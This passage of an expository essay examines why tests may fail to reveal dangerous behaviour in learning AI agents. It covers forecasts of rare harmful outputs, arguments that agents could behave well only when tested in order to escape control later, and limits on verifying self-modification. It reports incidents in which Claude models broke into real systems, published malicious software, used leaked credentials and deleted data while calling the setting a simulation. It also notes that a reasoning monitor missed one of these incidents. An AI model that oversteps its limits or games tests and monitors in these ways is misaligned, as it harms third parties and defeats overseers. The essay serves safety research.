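A limit from earlier tests also remains valid if the testers know that learning never makes failures more likely, but they need evidence for that too. A developer who tests every new version faces the additional problems of repeated testing.

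### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The tests discussed so far have only two possible results, success or failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from the same number of queries by measuring how close a model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a query that it nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

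Small probabilities matter when there are many queries. Suppose that every query has a one in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries then has a 95% chance of showing no failures. But even if the model and its users stay the same, 100,000 queries in use have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Some queries are far more dangerous than others. To forecast the worst one in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They found that its logarithm often follows a power law. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻². Increasing the number of queries tenfold has halved the exponent, from −4 to −2. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10⁻¹ among 10,000 queries and 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about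 32%, among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, after transforming them so that a power law becomes a straight line. The method relies on extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. They assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel.

They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

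Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without waiting for the model to write it. This measurement leaves out every other wording that would give the same information. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. Its forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

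The method also worked for some choices that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about actions like gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instructions in the test had raised that probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most useful, the average error was 14 points. The questions were artificial, and a model may act differently in a real task than its answers suggest.

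This is good evidence that near misses can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test. It is consistent with Moore because it adds an assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. A combination lock violates that assumption. If a model behaves badly only after one exact phrase, and every other query has an elicitation probability of zero, the ten highest values in the test give no sign of the failure.

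Measuring very small probabilities by sampling also takes a lot of computation, because an answer with a one-in-a-million chance usually takes about a million samples to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of answers needed by steering the model towards harmful ones and then correcting for the steering. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the steered model, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using estimates from its own sampling method as inputs for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

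Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in testing and in use come from the same source, and their forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They didn't study attackers who change their queries in response to what works, and they kept the model fixed. If an agent keeps learning, the same query's elicitation probability may be different next month, so a forecast from today's values could be too high or too low.

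They suggest measuring the highest elicitation probabilities continuously while a model is in use, which would suit a learning agent better than a single forecast. If the probabilities rose after an update, developers could see the change before any harmful answer appeared. The measurements would also be based on queries that users had sent.

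## Why results in tests may not carry over to use

A forecast based on test queries works only if the agent treats those queries like real ones. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that testers can't rely on this for agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

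### A dilemma for testers

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible has a strong incentive to stop people from ever withholding the reward, if it gets the chance.
2. It will lose that chance if it misbehaves in a test, because people will shut it down or change it.
3. A test either gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control or it doesn't.
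4. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, so the test is dangerous.
5. If there is no real opportunity, a sufficiently capable agent will recognise this and behave well, so a good result tells people nothing.

Whether a dishonest agent behaves well in a test can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose testers leave two dishonest agents alone with €10,000 each, and will shut down any agent that takes the money. The first agent considers only the next hour and takes it. The second expects that passing the test will give it a 50% chance of managing €1 million later, which it could steal. Waiting is worth €500,000 to it on average, so it leaves the €10,000 alone and passes, even though it is the more dangerous agent.

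Step 5 is the weak point, because an opportunity can be fake without the agent knowing. If the agent cannot tell a test from real use, it will act the same way in both, and the test will be safe and informative. So the argument depends on how well the agent can recognise tests and what it does when it is unsure.

An agent that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test must recognise nearly every test to avoid being caught. If it misses one test in ten, independently, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests. A more cautious agent could do much better. Suppose it would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it could gain by misbehaving in real use. It will then misbehave only if it is more than 90% sure that the situation is real, so it will pass any test when it sees at least a 10% chance that it is being tested. The same caution would make it behave well in real use whenever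 it had that much doubt, so developers can gain some safety just by making tests and real use hard to tell apart.

One way to build a convincing test is to take the record of a real task, cut it off just before a decision and ask the model for its next action without carrying it out. For a single action, this can be as realistic as the original task. A longer test requires simulating the world's responses. If each simulated response gives the agent a 2% chance of noticing that something is wrong, the chance that it notices within 100 responses is 87%. Long plans are therefore the hardest to test, which supports Cohen and colleagues' argument as it applies to the agents they have in mind.

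The argument doesn't apply to every agent that learns. An agent has a reason to pass a test dishonestly only if it wants something it can get after the test and understands that the result affects its chances of getting it. KataGo meets neither condition. OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, which makes the first step more plausible for language models. But doing what a grader wants on a coding task falls far short of planning to take control of the reward.

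Cohen and colleagues say only that testing is unlikely to uncover these tendencies. To justify a ban, they must also assume that other evidence, such as a proof or an examination of the agent's internal workings, can't make up for what testing misses. That assumption seems reasonable today for large neural networks, but that could change.

### Two rules that fit the same record

Tests can mislead even when the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent has behaved well in 1,000 tests in a sandbox, a restricted setting where it can do no real harm. This record fits both the rule "it always behaves well" and the rule "it behaves well in a sandbox and badly elsewhere". Moore's theorem establishes the same point for machines with a finite number of states.

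The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in the 1950s. We can call an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2030 or later will be blue.

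More sandbox tests don't help distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in a sandbox. Suppose that before testing, an observer gives the first a 99% chance and the second 1%. Either agent would pass every test, so after 1,000 successful tests the odds are still 99 to 1. Those results would be strong evidence against an agent that fails 1% of the time everywhere, because such an agent has only about a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000.

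Good behaviour in tests is still some reason to expect good behaviour in use. If it were not, the same reasoning would stop us from predicting the colour of emeralds. Observers usually have other reasons to think one rule more likely than another, such as its simplicity, what they know about the mechanism, and how the thing came to be the way it is.

Suppose "grue" means green if examined before 2030 and otherwise blue, and "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. Goodman pointed out that "green" seems simpler than "grue" only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". If we start with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date, because it means grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen. He preferred "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. In practice, simplicity also gives little reason to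 expect that an agent has learned to "behave well" rather than to "do what the grader rewards". The two rules are about equally simple, and they produce the same behaviour as long as a competent grader is watching.

Knowing how something works is often better evidence than its test results alone. Engineers trust crash tests because they know how a car's frame absorbs an impact, and the frame will work in the same way on a public road. Similarly, nothing in an emerald could make its colour depend on whether somebody has examined it. But an agent can notice signs that it is in a test and change what it does. To rule this out, people would have to know something about the agent's internal workings, much as one fact about the causes of recovery settled what Bellot and colleagues' medical AI would do.

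Training history can also make it less likely that an agent has learned a rule that applies only in sandboxes, if developers rewarded it for good behaviour in thousands of varied situations, many of them hard to distinguish from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on evidence of this kind. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour pervasively, citing tests, the way the current models were trained, experience with earlier models, and experiments with training designed to produce misalignment. It argues separately that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low.

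Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, so every green emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". For a learning agent, that date could be the date of its next update, since even a perfect test covers only the version of the agent that was tested.

### Can models tell tests from use?

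Current models can recognise at least some tests, but it's hard to say how often. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk report is that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning can give too low a figure, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

The count can also overstate how well a model spots tests. If a model describes 90% of tests as simulated, but also describes 90% of real tasks that way, it can't tell the difference. Testers therefore need to know how often the model describes real tasks as simulated, and in 2026 they got some of this evidence by accident.

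### Models that called the internet a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each test asked a model to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its products.

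In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get into its target by publishing malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent hours trying to register an account before it succeeded. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used these to enter the company's live database.

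Mythos 5 wrote throughout the task that it was in a simulation. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents. The company thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. If so, the models mistook the real world for a test. Cohen and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an agent behaves well because it recognises a test.

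| Kind of agent | If it thinks it is in a test | If it thinks the situation is real | Its test results look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides harmful aims | Behaves well | Behaves badly | Too good |
| Careless in simulations | Behaves badly | Behaves well | Too bad |

An agent of the second kind is dangerous in use only when it mistakes use for a test. By September, however, Anthropic no longer thought this fully explained what had happened, and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

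Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident separately, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise a real system, but it seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

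The researchers also went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue. It wrote that the target might be real far more often (rising from about 11% to 88% of runs), but it went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It reliably dropped the original plan only when a message stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

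This is good evidence that a mistaken belief was not the main cause, at least at that point in the task, but the actual cause is less clear. An instruction to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. The researchers suspect that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. If so, a short test may miss behaviour that appears only after many steps.

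The other models behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when the researchers reran it from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared the fictional target's name. It downloaded user data and deleted records.

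According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

These incidents fit the fourth step of Cohen and colleagues' argument surprisingly well. The tests had come to involve real systems, so they revealed how the models would act on such systems, but this also made the tests dangerous. Anthropic's ordinary tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no intended solution within its limits.

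Anthropic has since added such exercises. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was correct. The lower rate is encouraging, but the experiment can't show whether these models would stop in a real system or mistake it for a simulation too.

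The models' stated beliefs also affected the people and programs monitoring them. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage and recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

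### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

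If a model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, people don't need to know whether it would want to. They do need to know what it can do, though, and a model that hides its aims might also hide its abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. The argument from limited ability also gets weaker as models improve, and an agent that keeps learning can improve between one test and the next.

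Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A report from such methods is weak evidence even if its conclusion is correct. Suppose a method reports "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. An observer who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 86% sure after reading a report of "low risk".

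The reviewers also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

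A clean record in use can provide some of the evidence that tests can't, as long as somebody would have noticed a failure. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. In August of that year, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment, which concerned the released model, but the break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 records, also missed it. A later search of 481 million records found no other incident as serious.

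In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, from AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much more access this time, and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

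## Checking each self-modification before it is accepted

METR's reviews of Anthropic's models applied to the models as they were on a particular date. If an agent keeps changing after that, developers can check each change separately and accept it only if it makes the agent better. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification, such as a set of tests, a network trained to score answers, or a second language model that reviews code. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can always be right if agents may be arbitrary programs. They also wrote versions of their three main theorems for the proof checker Lean.

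### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues give every program a true score, which may depend on everything the program would ever do. A gate is sound if it accepts only changes that raise the true score, and complete if it accepts every such change. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. The theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete if it always halts, meaning that it accepts or rejects every proposal after a finite time.

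The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Somebody then proposes replacing it with a candidate that has these instructions:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace the current agent with this candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

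The gate always halts, so it must either accept or reject the candidate. If it accepts, the candidate scores 0, which is no better than the current agent, so the gate isn't sound. If it rejects, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement and isn't complete.

To run the gate on itself, the candidate needs a description of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. It states that for any mechanical procedure that turns programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here the procedure turns any program e into the program "run the gate on e, then do the opposite of what the gate predicts", and the candidate is the program whose behavior this procedure leaves unchanged.

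The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its success rate on a set of coding tasks, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

Moser and colleagues admit that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed current agent, "better than the current agent" is such a property. Their proof also constructs a candidate that defeats the gate, which they see as a formal counterpart of an agent that learns to exploit its evaluator. The comparison is rather loose, since an agent can exploit a weak set of tests without containing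 a copy of them. The theorem is about the worst case, and they say it doesn't rule out useful gates for restricted kinds of agent.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Developers may not need a correct verdict on every candidate. A search procedure that finds one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one would be enough. Moser and colleagues prove that this is also impossible, even if the procedure can read the program that generates the list. Suppose the first proposal is a candidate that runs the search, outputs 0 if the search chooses it, and outputs 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current agent. If the search chooses the candidate, the candidate is not an improvement. If it chooses a copy or nothing, the candidate is an improvement that the search missed.

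A gate that makes random choices is also subject to the first theorem. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and gives the right verdict on every candidate with probability at least two thirds. Because it always halts, it uses only a limited number of tosses on each candidate, so another program can work through every possible sequence of tosses. If the gate uses three tosses and accepts in six of the eight possible sequences, its chance of accepting is 75%, so the candidate must be an improvement. The second program would therefore always be right without tossing any coins, which the first theorem rules out.

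Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists. Hiding the code can be a useful defence against a particular attacker, though it gets weaker as the attacker sees which proposals the gate accepts and learns to predict its decisions. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help, because whatever its memory contains, some candidate would defeat it.

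The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, which Moser and colleagues regard as a reason to involve people. But the lack of a theorem isn't evidence that people do better. A reviewer who spends an hour on each change can't check an unlimited amount of behaviour either.

### What a time limit restores

Real tests run for a limited time. Suppose a program's timed score is 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. A gate can calculate this score by running the program for T steps. If the gate also limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one, it can check them all, choose one that raises the timed score whenever one exists, and otherwise choose none.

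The self-referential candidate no longer causes the gate to make a wrong decision. Its first instruction is to run the gate, which runs the candidate for up to T steps. The candidate would have to finish simulating itself and then do more work, all within T steps, which is impossible. It runs out of time and gets a timed score of 0, so rejecting it is correct.

But if the candidate kept running after the time limit, it would find that the gate had rejected it and would then output 1. The gate correctly judged the candidate's score within the time limit, but the candidate's true score is 1, so the gate still missed a real improvement, as the first theorem requires.

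That may well be the question people care about. Schmidhuber (2003) argued in *Gödel Machines* that the infinite range of cases in Rice's theorem is irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. But the calculation can still take far too long. For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, Moser and colleagues need a fixed number of steps, a finite set of possible responses and exact probabilities for each response. With ten possible responses at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for real users either. A practical gate has to test a sample of histories, so it can make mistakes even about the timed score.

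### When every accepted change makes the agent worse

Even a perfect gate for the timed score can let an agent get steadily worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs. For example, an agent might face six tasks with a limit of 10 minutes each. The original agent solves all six but takes 11 minutes on each. Each update lets the agent solve one task almost instantly but makes it fail another.

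| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the timed score rises each time. The losses don't lower the score, since the tasks that the agent now fails were already scoring 0. This is proxy drift, in which a measured score goes up while the thing it stands for goes down. It happens here even though no program in the series refers to itself or tries to exploit the gate.

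Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. With 15 minutes per task, the original agent scores 6 and the third update scores 3, so the developers would see the loss. They could then go back to the original if they had kept a copy. But if an agent's slow solutions took 20 minutes, the longer tests would still miss the loss. It is also unknown how fast the loss could grow if whatever proposes the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

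Whether this is a loss depends on what people want from the agent. If nobody would wait more than ten minutes for an answer, the timed score is the right measure and all three updates are improvements. The same pattern could occur when a test leaves out something other than time, for example if an agent passed more tests after each update but wrote code that was harder to maintain.

### How many safe changes can a statistical gate accept?

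A sound gate never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, allows some mistakes and asks whether the total risk can stay finite while the agent keeps changing forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite and the sum of the tₙ to be infinite. The first condition leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and the second means that it doesn't in effect stop accepting safe ones.

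These conditions conflict because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose that the gate measures some features of each change and accepts it if the features fall in a region A. Let L be how many times more likely those features are for a safe change than for an unsafe one. Write E for the average over unsafe changes, and 1_A for a quantity that is 1 if the gate accepts and 0 if it doesn't. Then

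δ = E[1_A] and t = E[L × 1_A].

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any number α above 1, it gives

t ≤ (E[L^α])^(1/α) × (E[1_A])^((α−1)/α) = C × δ^β,

where β = (α − 1)/α and C is the first factor, which doesn't depend on the gate's choice of A. Since β is less than 1, t may be much larger than δ, but it has to shrink towards zero when δ does.

For example, suppose the gate gives each change a safety score. The scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of safe changes follow the same curve with mean 1, so the separation between the curves is 1. With α = 3, the bound is t ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3). If the gate accepts one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most 272 in a million safe changes.

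Suppose the risk at step n is δₙ = 0.61/n², so that the risks add up to 1. The bound on tₙ then falls in proportion to 1/n^(4/3), and the bounds add up to about 7. So even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would accept no more than about seven on average, however long the agent ran. Scrivens proves that this total is finite whenever the risk falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1 and C is finite for a large enough α.

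If the number of steps is fixed, it is best to spread the risk evenly across them. With a million steps and a total risk of 1, the gate can accept one unsafe change in a million, so it must reject every change with a safety score below about 4.75. A safe change scores higher than that with probability 0.0000872, so the gate can accept about 87 safe changes in a million steps.

| Steps | Most safe changes accepted, on average |
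|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

The figure of 87 applies if all the proposed changes are safe, and the total risk of 1 applies if they are all unsafe. If half are safe, the gate accepts on average about 44 safe changes and 0.5 unsafe ones. A total risk of 1 isn't especially cautious, since if all million changes were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

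The two conditions are compatible if the risk falls slowly enough. With δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) for n ≥ 2, the total risk is finite, but the bounds on tₙ add up to infinity. With these bell curves, the number of safe changes the best gate accepts does grow without limit. Scrivens acknowledges the exception but replies that the growth is so slow that the ceiling for a fixed number of steps still matters.

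That ceiling depends heavily on the separation. Scrivens reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 in three control systems. For a million steps, the ceiling would be less than 2 at a separation of 0.09, about 2,900 at a separation of 2, and about 597,000 at a separation of 5. Combining evidence can make C much larger, although Scrivens argues that combining several classifiers can't help because the combination is itself a classifier and is subject to the same bound. If a gate could use 25 independent measurements that each had a separation of 1, their average would have a separation of 5. Finding 25 independent signs of danger would be hard, for the same reason that Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

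Scrivens also assumes that changes vary continuously, that their features follow the same distributions at every step, and that no set of features belongs only to safe changes. An agent that learns to propose better changes, or to make bad ones look good, would violate the second assumption.

### Is the comparison with a verifier fair?

Scrivens contrasts the 87 accepted changes with 500,000 for a gate that uses a mathematical guarantee. Suppose people have checked that a robot's controller always keeps it at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and they know that changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most 4d metres. Any change smaller than 0.5 is then safe, because it moves the path by less than 2 metres. The gate accepts these changes and rejects all others, so it never accepts an unsafe one, at least in the situations that people checked. The figure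 of 500,000 assumes that half of all safe changes are this small.

This comparison between proof and statistics is unfair. Scrivens proves that if safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere, a gate that accepts no unsafe changes can't accept any safe ones. The verifier does better only because no changes close to the original controller are unsafe, so the overlap assumption is false there. A classifier with the size of the change as a feature could follow the same rule. The verifier's advantage comes from information about how far the robot stays from obstacles and how strongly the parameters affect its path, and a proof is one way to use that information.

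Counting accepted changes also exaggerates the verifier's usefulness. All 500,000 accepted changes lie within 0.5 of the original controller, so the agent cannot move further away until somebody checks a new starting point. Scrivens estimates that the safe region for a language model with about 7 billion parameters fits only about two training steps.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and all 50 changes inside the region were safe. By the rule of three, that result alone supports only a failure rate below about 6%. The stronger claim that no change inside the region is unsafe depends on an estimate of how strongly the parameters affect the model. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, didn't double. Proving that a change won't make a model harmful would be much harder.

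### Accepting only improvements with a proof

The best-known gate that requires a proof belongs to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The machine's first program contains one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, its surroundings and its utility function. The search tries out many short programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those that the designer considered more promising. The machine rewrites itself when it has proved that

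expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing with the current program.

Continuing with the current program includes searching for other rewrites. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 12, but could expect to find one worth 15 if it searched a little longer. If switching would prevent it from ever finding the second one, it should wait. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, but it is optimal only if the axioms are true, and only compared with what the current program would go on to find. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can make a harmful change even though its proof is valid.

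Some proofs may be fairly easy, because the machine only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating either one exactly. For example, it might prove that making part of its proof search twice as fast will save far more time than the change takes.

But the machine will never find some improvements. Suppose the current agent searches for a contradiction in the gate's axioms and outputs 1 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent will search forever and score 0, so a candidate that immediately outputs 1 would be an improvement. To prove this, the gate would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

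Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list everything the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the real improvements, because that would require recognising every agent that fails by running forever.

Schmidhuber says these limits shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either when a rewrite has no proof. That seems wrong about engineering, where people often adopt a change because it worked in trials. Recent coding agents that edit themselves do the same. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe systems that favour the versions with the best scores on programming tests, and find that these scores don't match the versions' potential for further self-improvement.

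### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent finds it especially hard to approve changes to the part of itself that reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals when one cannot predict its actions.

An agent's most obvious reason to trust its successor is that the successor will act only after proving that the action is safe. To rely on this, the agent has to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If the two use the same axioms, the agent has to prove this about its own axioms, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to doing so. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem, if a system that includes basic arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X.

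To see why, suppose the system proves "if X is provable, then X". Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then X", which refers to itself much as Moser and colleagues' candidate does.

1. If S is provable, then X is provable, because the system can combine S with the fact that S is provable.
2. By the assumption, if X is provable, then X. So if S is provable, then X.
3. This is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
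4. The system can check that proof, so it knows that S is provable. With S, this gives X.

Now let X be "deleting the backups is safe". If the agent trusts its own proofs about every sentence, including X, it can prove that deleting the backups is safe. By the same reasoning, it can prove that deleting them is unsafe. An agent that fully trusts its own axioms can therefore prove anything, so its proofs are worthless. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief once they allow sentences like S, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

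A system can still prove that a weaker system is sound. Suppose an agent reasons from the axioms of arithmetic plus ten extra axioms, each stating that arithmetic and the extra axioms before it prove only truths. The agent can trust a successor that has the first nine extra axioms, which can trust one that has the first eight. After ten changes, no extra axioms are left, and the last agent can't approve a successor that reasons as it does.

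Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents", because they wanted a design that could repeat itself like tiles on a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which infinitely many agents can each justify the next without falling below a fixed level of deductive power. Such solutions can restrict the agent's goal. A discussion of one method, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, explains that the goal has to be to keep the world safe for at least a certain number of steps. The agent thinks its reasoning might be inconsistent after that, but its goal doesn't depend on what happens then.

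An agent that trusts its future versions too easily has a different problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point. It proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, and concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

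### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) then showed how a reasoner could trust its own later beliefs. Its algorithm gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it each day. The paper treats this probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The prices must not let any efficiently computable trading strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the algorithm kept overpricing shares in some recognisable kind of sentence, a trader could keep profiting by selling them.

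It follows that the algorithm learns to trust itself, roughly in the sense that

P_now(X, given that P_later(X) > 95%) ≥ 95%.

On the assumption that it will later assign X a probability above 95%, the algorithm now assigns X a probability of at least about 95%. It doesn't need to work out what its later probabilities will be or the reasons for them. This is a limited form of the trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for proofs, and it avoids the contradiction because it is approximate.

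The theory also gives a sensible answer about the candidate that is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. Suppose the gate accepts any candidate it considers at least 50% likely to be an improvement. This candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate gives that a probability below 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of sentences like this, the probabilities approach 50%. The gate's verdict is still wrong every time, but developers could treat a probability so close to the threshold as a warning and refer the case to a person.

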